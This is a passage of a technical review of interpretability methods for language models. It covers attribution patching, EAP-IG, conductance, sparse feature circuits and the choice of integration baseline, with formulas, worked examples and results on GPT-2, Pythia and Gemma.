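Nanda had pointed out that attribution patching could handle pairs of components in this way. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned the idea into edge attribution patching (EAP), which finds circuits by scoring all the edges and keeping those with the largest absolute scores. They compared it with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that patches edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference. They tested how well each method recovered circuits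 that researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP did best on two of three tasks and used a small fraction of the compute.

EAP's individual scores were much less impressive. Syed and colleagues compared them with the measured effects of patching on a Python docstring completion task. The R² was 0.27, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean that EAP overstates effects about twofold. Noise in the scores would also flatten the line, so the slope is weak evidence of a consistent overstatement. They ran this check only on the docstring task, where the model was small enough for them to patch every edge.

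The outliers they examined were overestimates, whereas a saturated clean run would produce underestimates. As they moved an edge's activation gradually from clean to corrupted, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overestimated the total change. All of these edges started at the embedding layer. Their explanation was that a weighted average of two tokens' embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

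### Averaging over blended prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP-IG, which feeds the model exactly such averages. It needs a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, so that the embeddings line up position by position. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, such pairs are easy to construct from templates but much harder to find for natural text or multi-step behaviour. The procedure is as follows:

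1. Run the model on both prompts and record the change in every component's output.
2. Blend the two sets of token embeddings in m steps. At step k, each position receives the corrupted embedding plus k/m of the difference between clean and corrupted.
3. Run the model on each blend, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to every receiver's input.
4. Average each receiver's m gradients, and take the dot product with the change in each sender's output.

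In symbols, with e for the token embeddings of a prompt,

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z_u,clean − z_u,corr) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(e_corr + (k/m)(e_clean − e_corr)), with k running from 1 to m.

If the two prompts differ in one name, only one position changes along the path, and halfway along, that position holds a vector midway between those for the two names. The last blend is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with m = 1 is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP but still far less time than 32,491 patches.

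### Total change in place of a changing rate

EAP-IG resembles IG with edges in place of inputs, but it also makes an approximation that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The path from corrupted to clean is straight for the embeddings but not for activations deeper in the network, because components respond nonlinearly to their inputs. As the embeddings move steadily from corrupted to clean, a head's output may barely change for most of the path and then change abruptly.

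Let t be the position along the path, from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean one. Let z_u(t) be the sender's output at that point, and gᵥ(t) the gradient at the receiver's input. Over a short stretch dt, the sender's output changes by (dz_u/dt) dt, and through this edge it changes the metric by gᵥ(t) · (dz_u/dt) dt. Adding up the stretches gives

C(u → v) = ∫₀¹ gᵥ(t) · (dz_u/dt) dt.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced this quantity for individual neurons and called it conductance. The paper applies the chain rule to IG at the input to find how much of the attribution flows through each neuron. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance is IG along the curved path that the hidden layer follows.

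EAP-IG replaces the changing rate dz_u/dt with the total change, Δz_u = z_u(1) − z_u(0), and takes it outside the integral. Writing ḡᵥ for the average gradient, the error this introduces is

C(u → v) − Δz_u · ḡᵥ = ∫₀¹ (gᵥ(t) − ḡᵥ) · (dz_u/dt − Δz_u) dt.

The right-hand side is a covariance, which is zero if the sender's output changes at a constant rate or the receiver's gradient stays constant. Otherwise, EAP-IG's error grows as the sender's fastest changes coincide more closely with unusually high or low sensitivity in the metric.

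The two-token head shows how large the error can be. Suppose that one sender determines the gap s between the two attention scores, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 8 in the clean run, and let the metric be the attention weight. The true effect is 0.4997 whatever route s takes. With enough steps for the sum to match the integral, the estimates are:

| How s moves along the path | Conductance | EAP-IG | EAP |
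|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily: 8t | 0.4997 | 0.4997 | 0.0027 |
| Slowly, then fast: 8t² | 0.4997 | 0.953 | 0.0027 |
| Fast, then slowly: 8(2t − t²) | 0.4997 | 0.280 | 0.0027 |

In the second row, s changes slowly where the sigmoid is steep, so too many of the sampled gradients are large. In the third, s changes quickly there, so too few are. EAP-IG is off by a factor of about two in each case, compared with EAP's factor of 186.

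Errors of this size can put edges in the wrong order. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, construct a model with two branches whose outputs are added together. Patching the first branch changes the output by 2/3 and patching the second changes it by 1, yet EAP-IG scores them 10/9 and 1. (Their figures are three times as large because they don't divide by the length of the path, which doesn't affect the order.) Most of the first branch's movement happens in the middle of the path, where it doesn't affect the output, but EAP-IG still multiplies that movement by the average gradient. They prove that conductance always orders such branches correctly.

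Conductance also restores completeness in a form suited to edges. Conductances over any cut, a set of edges that every route from input to output crosses exactly once, sum to M(clean) − M(corrupted), whereas EAP-IG scores generally do not. Scores over all 32,491 edges shouldn't sum to this difference, because the same effect passes through many edges in succession and is counted at each one.

The embedding layer is an exception because its output moves in a straight line, so EAP-IG and conductance give the same scores for the 445 edges that leave it. Those edges form a cut, and with enough steps their EAP-IG scores must sum to the full difference in the metric. *CircuitKIT* describes EAP-IG as following a straight line between activations and satisfying completeness. This is correct for a version that interpolates one component's activation by itself, but the version with blended embeddings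 satisfies completeness only at this first cut.

Even when computed exactly, an edge's conductance can differ from the effect of patching that edge, so taking smaller steps doesn't remove the difference. The whole network changes together along the blended path, and conductance measures the edge's share of the combined effect, just as the query and the key split the credit in the earlier example.

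### KL divergence and its zero gradient

To score edges, a researcher needs a metric, and most metrics require a list of right and wrong answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't. It measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from what it was on the clean prompt:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i in the clean run and qᵢ its probability in the current run. The developers of ACDC recommended it for activation patching because it applies to any task.

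The divergence can't be used with EAP. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the clean run, where, as Syed and colleagues observed, all gradients vanish. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token i is qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero for every token when the two distributions are the same. Backpropagation therefore gives every edge a gradient of zero, whether or not any attention head is saturated.

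The two distributions differ on a blended prompt, so EAP-IG has nonzero derivatives to average. The last blend is the clean prompt, where the derivatives are still zero, so m = 5 gives four informative gradients.

Patching an edge can never lower the measure, because any departure from the clean distribution raises it. Edges that support the right answer therefore look the same as edges that oppose it. Wu and colleagues also ran into a numerical problem when Pythia-160M gave some tokens probabilities so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which made the divergence infinite.

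### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. This often leaves components, such as heads, whose output leads nowhere or that receive nothing from the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm that starts with only the output and builds the circuit backwards. At each step, it looks at the unused edges whose receiver is already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with its sender if that is new. After n steps, every component has a route to the output, but some may still have no incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues prune these components and anything that this disconnects.

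Using absolute scores keeps components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, several heads make the correct name less likely, and an account of the circuit without them would be incomplete.

The greedy rule takes the best edge available at each step, so it can miss a strong edge that lies behind a weak one. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced it with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The total scores rose considerably, but the circuits hardly improved. Across six combinations of model and task, the optimal selection brought circuits closer to the full model's behaviour in three and further from it in the other three.

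They suspected that the scores themselves were the limiting factor. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, 9.1 percent of the edges with non-negligible scores changed sign when they recomputed EAP-IG on different samples of the data. Reserving a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges before selecting the rest by absolute value reduced the circuit's distance from the full model on that task from 0.041 to 0.022. But this rule worsened the results in three of the six cases.

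Connectedness seems to matter more than optimality. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), switching to a greedy, connected construction with the same edge scores raised the area under EAP-IG's faithfulness curve by 0.81 on indirect object identification.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 Small

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when every edge outside it carries its corrupted value. Hanna and colleagues put it on a common scale:

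faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt. The goal was to find circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650, that scored at least 0.85.

They compared circuits built from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and the measured effects of patching each edge, with the greedy algorithm in each case. There were six tasks:

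| Task | Example of a clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | A third name replaces the second "John" | Logit difference |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | "man" or "woman" replaces the profession | Logit difference |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or later) | The first year ends in 01 | Probability difference |
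| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | Another capital | Logit difference |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | "key" replaces "keys" | Probability difference |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | An item from another category | Probability difference |

Integration did not improve results on indirect object identification. With the logit difference as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG circuits both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. Using KL divergence removed most of EAP-IG's shortfall, so the choice of metric mattered more here than whether the method used one gradient or five.

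The gender-bias results were similar but milder. Both approximations trailed patching in circuits of up to 500 edges, though they still exceeded 0.8.

EAP-IG did clearly better than EAP on the next two tasks, by about 0.1 in small circuits on greater-than and by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on capital–country. Patching wasn't clearly better than EAP-IG on either task.

On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, so many heads lacked inputs that pruning removed the entire circuit. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the embedding layer to the first feed-forward block, which a faithful circuit needs. This edge belongs to the first cut, where EAP-IG's total-change approximation introduces no error. EAP's worst overestimates on the docstring task also involved edges from the embedding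 layer, so a single gradient seems particularly unreliable for such edges, with scores that can be too low or too high.

On hypernymy, the gap between EAP and the other methods widened as circuits grew. With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit, while EAP's circuit was only half as faithful. Circuits based on actual patching weren't fully faithful either. Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that hurt performance.

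They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, without the patching circuits, which would have taken too much compute to find. EAP-IG did better wherever there was a visible difference.

These experiments are good evidence for preferring EAP-IG to EAP, but they don't show that saturated attention explains the difference. They don't separate the edges that enter queries and keys from the rest, and the one edge singled out as decisive enters a feed-forward block. The final softmax may also contribute to the difference. The two tasks on which integration didn't help both use logits, and EAP fell furthest behind on two tasks that use probabilities. Capital–country is an exception, since it uses logits and still shows a gap of at least 0.2.

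### Better circuits without better estimates

EAP-IG was meant to approximate activation patching more closely than EAP does, and Hanna and colleagues tested whether this explained its better circuits, with mixed results. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's error wasn't consistently smaller, and the two methods' errors differed by a tiny amount relative to their size. When all edges were ranked by absolute score, EAP's ranking agreed with the patching ranking significantly better than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG generally had more overlap with patching only among the top 50 or so edges.

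Differences in what the statistics measure explain part of the puzzle. Correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all double the true effects can correlate perfectly with them and still have large errors. It also depends heavily on the few edges with big effects. The ranking comparison used Kendall's coefficient, which counts how many pairs of edges two rankings place in the same order. GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and only 0.3 percent of them include one of the top 50, so EAP-IG could order those 50 perfectly and still score lower overall.

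It also makes sense that EAP would do better on the remaining edges. Patching starts from the clean run, so when an edge's activation hardly changes, the effect is almost exactly that change times the clean gradient, which is EAP's formula. EAP-IG averages in gradients from blended runs, where all the other activations have changed too. This helps when the clean gradient is misleadingly flat but otherwise adds error. Since most edges barely matter, EAP does better on most of them.

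The performance of a baseline that Nanda proposed suggests that avoiding bad misses matters more than accuracy. The baseline averages two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. Five-step EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement, and two-step EAP-IG did worse than the baseline. The two-token head shows the same pattern when s moves steadily from 0 to 8. Averaging the slopes at the two ends gives an estimate of 1.00, which is twice the true effect but high enough to put the edge near the top of a ranking. Two-step EAP-IG uses the slopes at 4 and 8, both in the flat region, and gives 0.07. The baseline would still fail if both ends were flat. A slower variant that interpolates activations instead of embeddings produced circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's.

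If accuracy were the main obstacle, correcting the total-change approximation should produce better circuits. Wu and colleagues tested this with CEAP, which scores edges by conductance. CEAP multiplies each blend's gradient by the sender's change over that one step, so it needs no more passes than EAP-IG. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, so it finds a more stable set of edges. But its circuits weren't consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL they were more faithful for nearly all the subject–verb templates, and the results on the other two tasks were inconclusive.

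Their explanation is that testing a circuit produces activations that were not on the path used to score its edges. When a thousand edges carry clean values and the other 31,000 carry corrupted ones, the activations match neither the clean run nor any blend of the clean and corrupted runs. The same problem affects exact patching effects, which Hanna and colleagues found were not always the best basis for a circuit. Each patch measures the effect of one edge while all the others are clean, but in the final test almost all the others are corrupted.

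Zhang and Wang express the difference as a second-order expansion, in which patching several components together adds an interaction term for every pair. Scores for single components don't include these terms. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also cautions that small errors in individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Measuring the interactions directly isn't practical, since GPT-2 Small alone has 528 million pairs. EAP-IG captures some interactions indirectly because its path moves all the edges together, which may be why it can produce a more faithful circuit than the patching effects it was designed to approximate.

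## Scoring sparse features

An edge from one head to another shows that the second head uses information from the first, but not what that information is. Heads, feed-forward blocks and even single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be faithful and still hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead. They scored the features with a form of IG that varies the feature activations along the path.

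### Autoencoders inside the model

Each autoencoder belongs to one location in the model, such as the output of layer 3's attention heads or the residual stream after layer 3. It splits the activation x at that location into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Here vᵢ is a fixed unit vector giving the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's activation, which is never negative and is zero for most features on any given token. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the features don't capture. Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders with 32,768 features each for Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two models. The error made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

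Dropping ε would change the model's output, so the scores would describe a slightly different model. Marks and colleagues therefore keep ε as a separate node with its own score. The right-hand side then equals x exactly, so substituting it for x leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and lets backpropagation compute a gradient for every fᵢ.

The implementation computes ε by subtracting the reconstruction from x, then holds ε constant when computing the features' gradients. Otherwise, any change fᵢ makes to the reconstruction would be cancelled by an opposite change in ε. x would stay the same, and every feature would get a gradient of exactly zero, whether or not anything is saturated. The implementation also passes the gradient at x straight back to earlier layers, so that the gradients there remain correct.

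### Moving one location at a time

A typical pair of prompts is "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a metric M that compares the log-probabilities of "is" and "are". Let a be the activation of one node, which is a number for a feature and a vector for an error. The one-gradient estimate of the node's effect is ordinary attribution patching, the change in a times the gradient ∇ₐM at its clean value. The integrated estimate averages the gradient over m = 10 points:

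(a_clean − a_corr) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₐM(a_corr + (k/m)(a_clean − a_corr)), with k running from 0 to m − 1.

The formula in the 2024 version of the paper omits the division by m, which the published version restores. The ten points start at the corrupted value and stop one step before the clean one, while EAP-IG leaves out the corrupted value. With ten points in the two-token example, where the true effect is 0.50, the first choice gives 0.60 and the second gives 0.40.

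The larger difference from EAP-IG is that this method blends activations at only one location, while EAP-IG blends the token embeddings and recomputes the rest of the model from them. Here, the model runs on the clean prompt, and at step k, every feature and the error at the chosen location take their blended values at every token position. Earlier activations keep their clean values, as does any information that bypasses the location through the residual stream, and the model recomputes everything downstream. Two nodes can share a path only if neither depends on the other, so each successive location needs its own ten passes, and the total number of passes grows with the depth of the network.

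In return, the path is straight where it matters. Since x is a sum of the features and the error, it moves in a straight line whenever they do. Let ḡ be the average gradient with respect to x along that line. By the chain rule, the score of feature i is

(fᵢ,clean − fᵢ,corr) × (vᵢ · ḡ),

and the score of the error is (ε_clean − ε_corr) · ḡ. Add them all up, and the total is (x_clean − x_corr) · ḡ, which is the IG score of the whole activation. With enough steps, this equals the effect of patching the entire location.

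The total score of the features and the error node doesn't depend on the autoencoder. A bad autoencoder only moves credit from the features to the error node. Later layers take input only from the residual stream, so patching it at every position turns the rest of the run into the corrupted run. The scores at each residual-stream location should therefore sum to M(clean) − M(corrupted). EAP-IG guarantees this sum only for the edges that leave the embedding layer.

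The two forms are easy to confuse. *SAGE* (2024), which evaluates sparse autoencoders, describes both as averaging gradients between the clean and corrupted activations, but only the form that interpolates activations directly does this. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the form that interpolates embeddings EAP-IG-inputs to distinguish it from the other.

IG can be exact for a location without being exact for the individual features in it. Suppose that feature A adds 5 to the gap between two attention scores, feature B adds 2 and the error adds 1, for a clean gap of 8, and that all three are 0 in the corrupted run. The metric is again the attention weight. IG gives A a score of 0.312, which is five eighths of the location's effect of 0.4997. Patching A alone only reduces the gap to 3, which lowers the weight by 0.047. A single gradient gives 0.0017. IG therefore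 overestimates A's own effect by a factor of about 7, and the single gradient underestimates it by a factor of 28. B's own effect is only 0.002, and the single gradient estimates it much more closely than IG does.

### Edges and thresholds

Marks and colleagues choose the nodes of a circuit by averaging each node's score over many prompts and keeping those whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. When all the prompts follow one template, they treat the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, where positions have no fixed role, they first sum the feature's scores over all positions.

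They then score each edge between the remaining nodes, from an upstream node u to a downstream node d, by multiplying the change in u, the slope of d with respect to u, and the slope of M with respect to d.

edge(u → d) = ∇_d M · (∂d/∂u) · (u_clean − u_corr)

An edge between the residual streams of two successive layers needs a correction, because u can also affect d through the attention heads or feed-forward block in between. Those paths have their own edges, so the formula subtracts their contribution from ∂d/∂u. If d is an error node, ∂d/∂u is a matrix that would take one backward pass per dimension to compute. Instead, the method computes ∇_d M first, treats it as a constant, and backpropagates from its dot product with d, which gives the product of ∇_d M and ∂d/∂u in a single pass.

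The method computes both slopes only on the clean run, so it integrates gradients when scoring nodes but not when scoring edges. If u affects d by determining where a saturated head attends, ∂d/∂u is close to zero, and the edge's score can fall below the threshold even though both nodes have high scores.

Sparse features add another flat region. An autoencoder's encoder sets a feature to exactly zero when its input is below a cutoff, so the slope there is also zero. For example, a plural-noun feature may be off in the clean run, "The teacher", and on in the other run, "The teachers". Its own score can still be high because its activation differs between the runs, but every edge into it scores zero because small upstream changes don't affect it in the clean run.

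*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) makes the related criticism that feature circuits and similar graphs estimate effects only on the features selected before an intervention. For autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, the paper finds that most of the change in feature activations comes from features entering or leaving the selection.

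### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, for which public autoencoders already existed. The task was to choose the verb form that matches the subject. There were four kinds of sentence:

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "is" and "are" |
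| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "likes" and "like" |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "do" and "does" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "has" and "have" |

The corrupted prompt changes only whether the subject is singular or plural. To measure faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset, whereas Hanna and colleagues used its corrupted value. A score of 0 therefore means the circuit does no better than the model with every node averaged. They left roughly the first third of the network intact because early features mostly detect particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit.

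For comparison, they built circuits from neurons with the same procedure:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a feature circuit that explains most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

This overstates the advantage of features, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. When the team removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits could no longer reach high faithfulness. Removing those in attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a forum post, similarly reports that ablating the residual-stream errors in a Gemma-2 2B agreement circuit completely destroyed performance. Neuron circuits also don't always need to be so large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026)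 controlled behaviour on this benchmark with about 100 feed-forward neurons, using a different attribution rule.

Marks and colleagues also tested circuit completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task, even with all the error nodes in place. Doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

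Circuits must be small to be interpreted by hand. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, raising the threshold left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, with a faithfulness of 0.21 for each circuit. In both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the boundaries of the clause. The models use the boundary features to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where other features promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but the circuits it describes recover only about a fifth of the models' performance.

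The faithfulness metric here evaluates only the nodes, because the ablations never cut an edge while leaving its nodes in place. So the edge scores, which rely on the single gradient, have much weaker support than the node scores.

In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues tested the node scores on a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. The training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They scored the features with a baseline of zero and found a Pythia circuit of 67 features, 55 of which they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced test set, ablating those 55 raised accuracy on profession from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Ablating 55 random features had almost no effect.

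### Estimates against exact patching

Marks and colleagues also checked both estimators against activation patching. They took 30 inputs from the relative-clause task in Pythia-70M and patched individual features and errors, one token position at a time. The results depended on where in the model a node was:

| Location | One gradient | Integrated, ten points |
|---|---|---|
| First layer's feed-forward block | Underestimates the effect | Significantly more accurate |
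| Residual stream in early layers | Underestimates the effect | Significantly more accurate |
| Attention outputs, later feed-forward blocks and later residual stream | Generally accurate | Little left to correct |

They used the integrated estimate in their experiments because it did better in the early layers. They found this improvement empirically. Completeness doesn't guarantee it, because they patched one feature at a time, while the integrated score comes from changing a whole location at once.

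The pattern is consistent with saturation, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause. A feature in the first layer can affect the queries and keys of almost every later head, so a saturated softmax anywhere downstream can shrink its gradient. The feature's effect also passes through every later feed-forward block and normalization step, which make the response nonlinear too. The errors do occur in a similar place to the edge that EAP missed in GPT-2 Small, which also led into the first feed-forward block.

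### Sentences with two readings

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses integrated feature scores to study garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which implies that the politician signed the bill, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can likewise end there or continue with "was". Hanna and Mueller used the difference in probability between the two continuations as their metric to find which features pushed the model towards each.

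They had no corrupted prompt, since both readings belong to the same sentence. The path therefore ran from zero to each feature's actual activation, again with ten steps. They kept features with an absolute score above 0.1 in Pythia-70M and 0.12 in Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "… signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "… knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
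| Gemma-2-2B | "… signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "… knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

A faithfulness of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit is missing many features that favour the garden-path reading. A threshold can easily cause this, because many small effects in the same direction can each fall below it but add up to a large one. As they lowered the threshold, faithfulness moved unevenly towards 1, but getting close required many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand.

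However, the high-scoring features had the expected effects. For sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", Hanna and Mueller switched on features that detect subjects, switched off those that detect objects, and adjusted features that mark the end of a clause. This reversed Pythia's preference between the two readings, while the same intervention on random features had no effect. The reversal also occurred on a dataset of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, although Hanna and Mueller had found the features using only 24 of each. On ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at once, which suggests that the model represents both possibilities.

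### Back to a single gradient

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The original procedure needed changes to work on these prompts.

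They grouped token positions by role, such as the arrows or the example answers, and added up each feature's effects within a group. The same feature at the arrows and at the answers therefore became two nodes. They also changed the metric to score every answer after the first, because scoring only the last answer often gave task-relevant features large negative effects on the other examples. For the feed-forward blocks, they used transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. In their faithfulness tests, they set nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages.

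They also dropped integration. Their implementation runs the ordinary model forward and backward once, without autoencoders, and records the activations and gradients. It then splits the activations into features and multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient. They describe attribution patching as a way to score many components efficiently, and it takes much less computation than ten-point IG, which needs ten passes for every location. In 2024, Marks and colleagues justified using IG despite the extra computation by saying that their models were small. But the published version of their work and Hanna and Mueller's study both used IG on Gemma-2-2B, so it is still feasible for a model with two billion parameters.

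Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the estimate that needs less compute with the measured effects of disabling nodes. The correlation was low before layer 6, and for attention outputs and transcoders it became adequate only in the last third of the model. They restricted the search to layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, partly because of these low correlations and partly because early features mostly track individual words. Marks and colleagues had excluded only the first two of Pythia's six layers.

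Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the quality of their autoencoders, the harder task or the grouping of positions might explain the poor estimates. The use of a single gradient is another obvious candidate, since Marks and colleagues found that it fails in early layers and that integration helps there. Computing integrated scores for the same nodes would show how much of the error comes from using a single gradient.

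Within the layers searched, the single gradient was good enough to find a mechanism. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. They contained features that detect a completed example of the task, almost always at the answers, and features that trigger the task, mostly at the arrows. In most tasks, ablating the first kind substantially reduced the activation of the second. However, disrupting a task required disabling several hundred features, compared with tens in the original work, so the highest-scoring features were less necessary here.

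The forum post *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* studies a larger model and replaces thresholds on IG scores with a learned mask. The mask has an on/off switch for each feature and is trained to keep the smallest set of features that preserves task performance. The post reports smaller circuits that recover more of the model's logit difference. This would be expected if interactions between features matter, because the mask is trained on all the features together, while a threshold is applied to each feature's score separately.

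## Choosing the baseline

Among the methods described so far, self-attention attribution starts its path from attention weights of zero, ACC++ from equal attention to every token, and EAP-IG from a corrupted prompt. By completeness, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), so changing the baseline x′ changes the quantity that the scores divide up. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, describe IG as a contrastive explanation of which features caused the model's prediction for the actual input rather than its prediction for the baseline. They add that there is no consensus on the best baseline. There may never be one, because each baseline gives IG a different contrast to explain.

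### One head, three baselines

Suppose that a head gives weights of 0.99 and 0.01 to two tokens. The output is linear, and a full unit of weight adds 1 if it goes to the first token and 0.8 if it goes to the second. The actual output is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998. A linear output has the same gradient everywhere, so each IG score is the change in a weight multiplied by 1 or 0.8. Saturation plays no part here, and the scores differ only because the baselines do:

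| Baseline weights | Output at baseline | First token's score | Second token's score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.49 | −0.392 | 0.098 |
| Corrupted run with the weights swapped (0.01, 0.99) | 0.802 | 0.98 | −0.784 | 0.196 |

In each row, the sum equals 0.998 minus the output at the baseline.

The second token's score goes from slightly positive to strongly negative, although its value vector raises the output in every case. The negative scores mean only that the head gives the token less attention than in the baseline. In the last two rows, the weights sum to 1 at both ends of the path, so the first token gains exactly the weight that the second loses. The scores 0.49 and −0.392 both come from moving 0.49 of the weight from the second token to the first, which raises the output by 0.49 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.098.

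The zero baseline measures the value of everything the head carries, while the other two measure the value of its choice between tokens. Suppose each token contributed 100 more per unit of weight, for totals of 101 and 100.8. The sum from the zero baseline would rise to 100.998, but the other two sums would stay at 0.098 and 0.196. A head that delivers nearly the same information wherever it attends can therefore seem very important when measured from the zero baseline, even though its choice of token hardly matters.

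Six baselines are common in this kind of work:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Can the model be in that state? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights zero | What does the information these heads carry add? | Not with an ordinary softmax, but some newer models come close | Pruning heads, or finding which attention weights matter |
| Uniform attention | What does the head's preference among tokens add? | Yes | Explaining where a head attends when there is no second prompt |
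| Corrupted prompt | What makes the output differ between these two prompts? | Yes, at the baseline itself | Studying a specific behaviour for which matched prompts exist |
| Dataset mean | What makes this prompt differ from the average? | Often not | Natural text, or circuits tested by mean ablation |
| Feature set to zero | What does this feature's presence add? | Yes for one feature, rarely for all of them together | Sparse features when there is no second prompt |
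| Neutral token, such as a mask | What does this word add to a text with a gap in its place? | Yes, if the model trained on that token | Scoring input words in models trained to fill gaps |

### Is zero attention neutral?

*Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes its baseline as a state in which the tokens in a layer do not attend to each other. One objection is that an ordinary softmax can't produce this state, because its weights always sum to 1, so later layers may respond strangely to an input they never received in training.

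Ouyang and colleagues object that the rest of the model still runs at the baseline. Information reaches the output through the residual stream and other heads, so F(0) may already be a confident prediction, and the scores then measure departures from that prediction. F(0) can also vary between inputs, which makes equal scores on two inputs hard to compare. Part of this objection rests on a misreading, because Ouyang and colleagues describe Hao and colleagues as scaling one head at a time, when the method scales a whole layer. But the residual stream and the heads in other layers do stay active.

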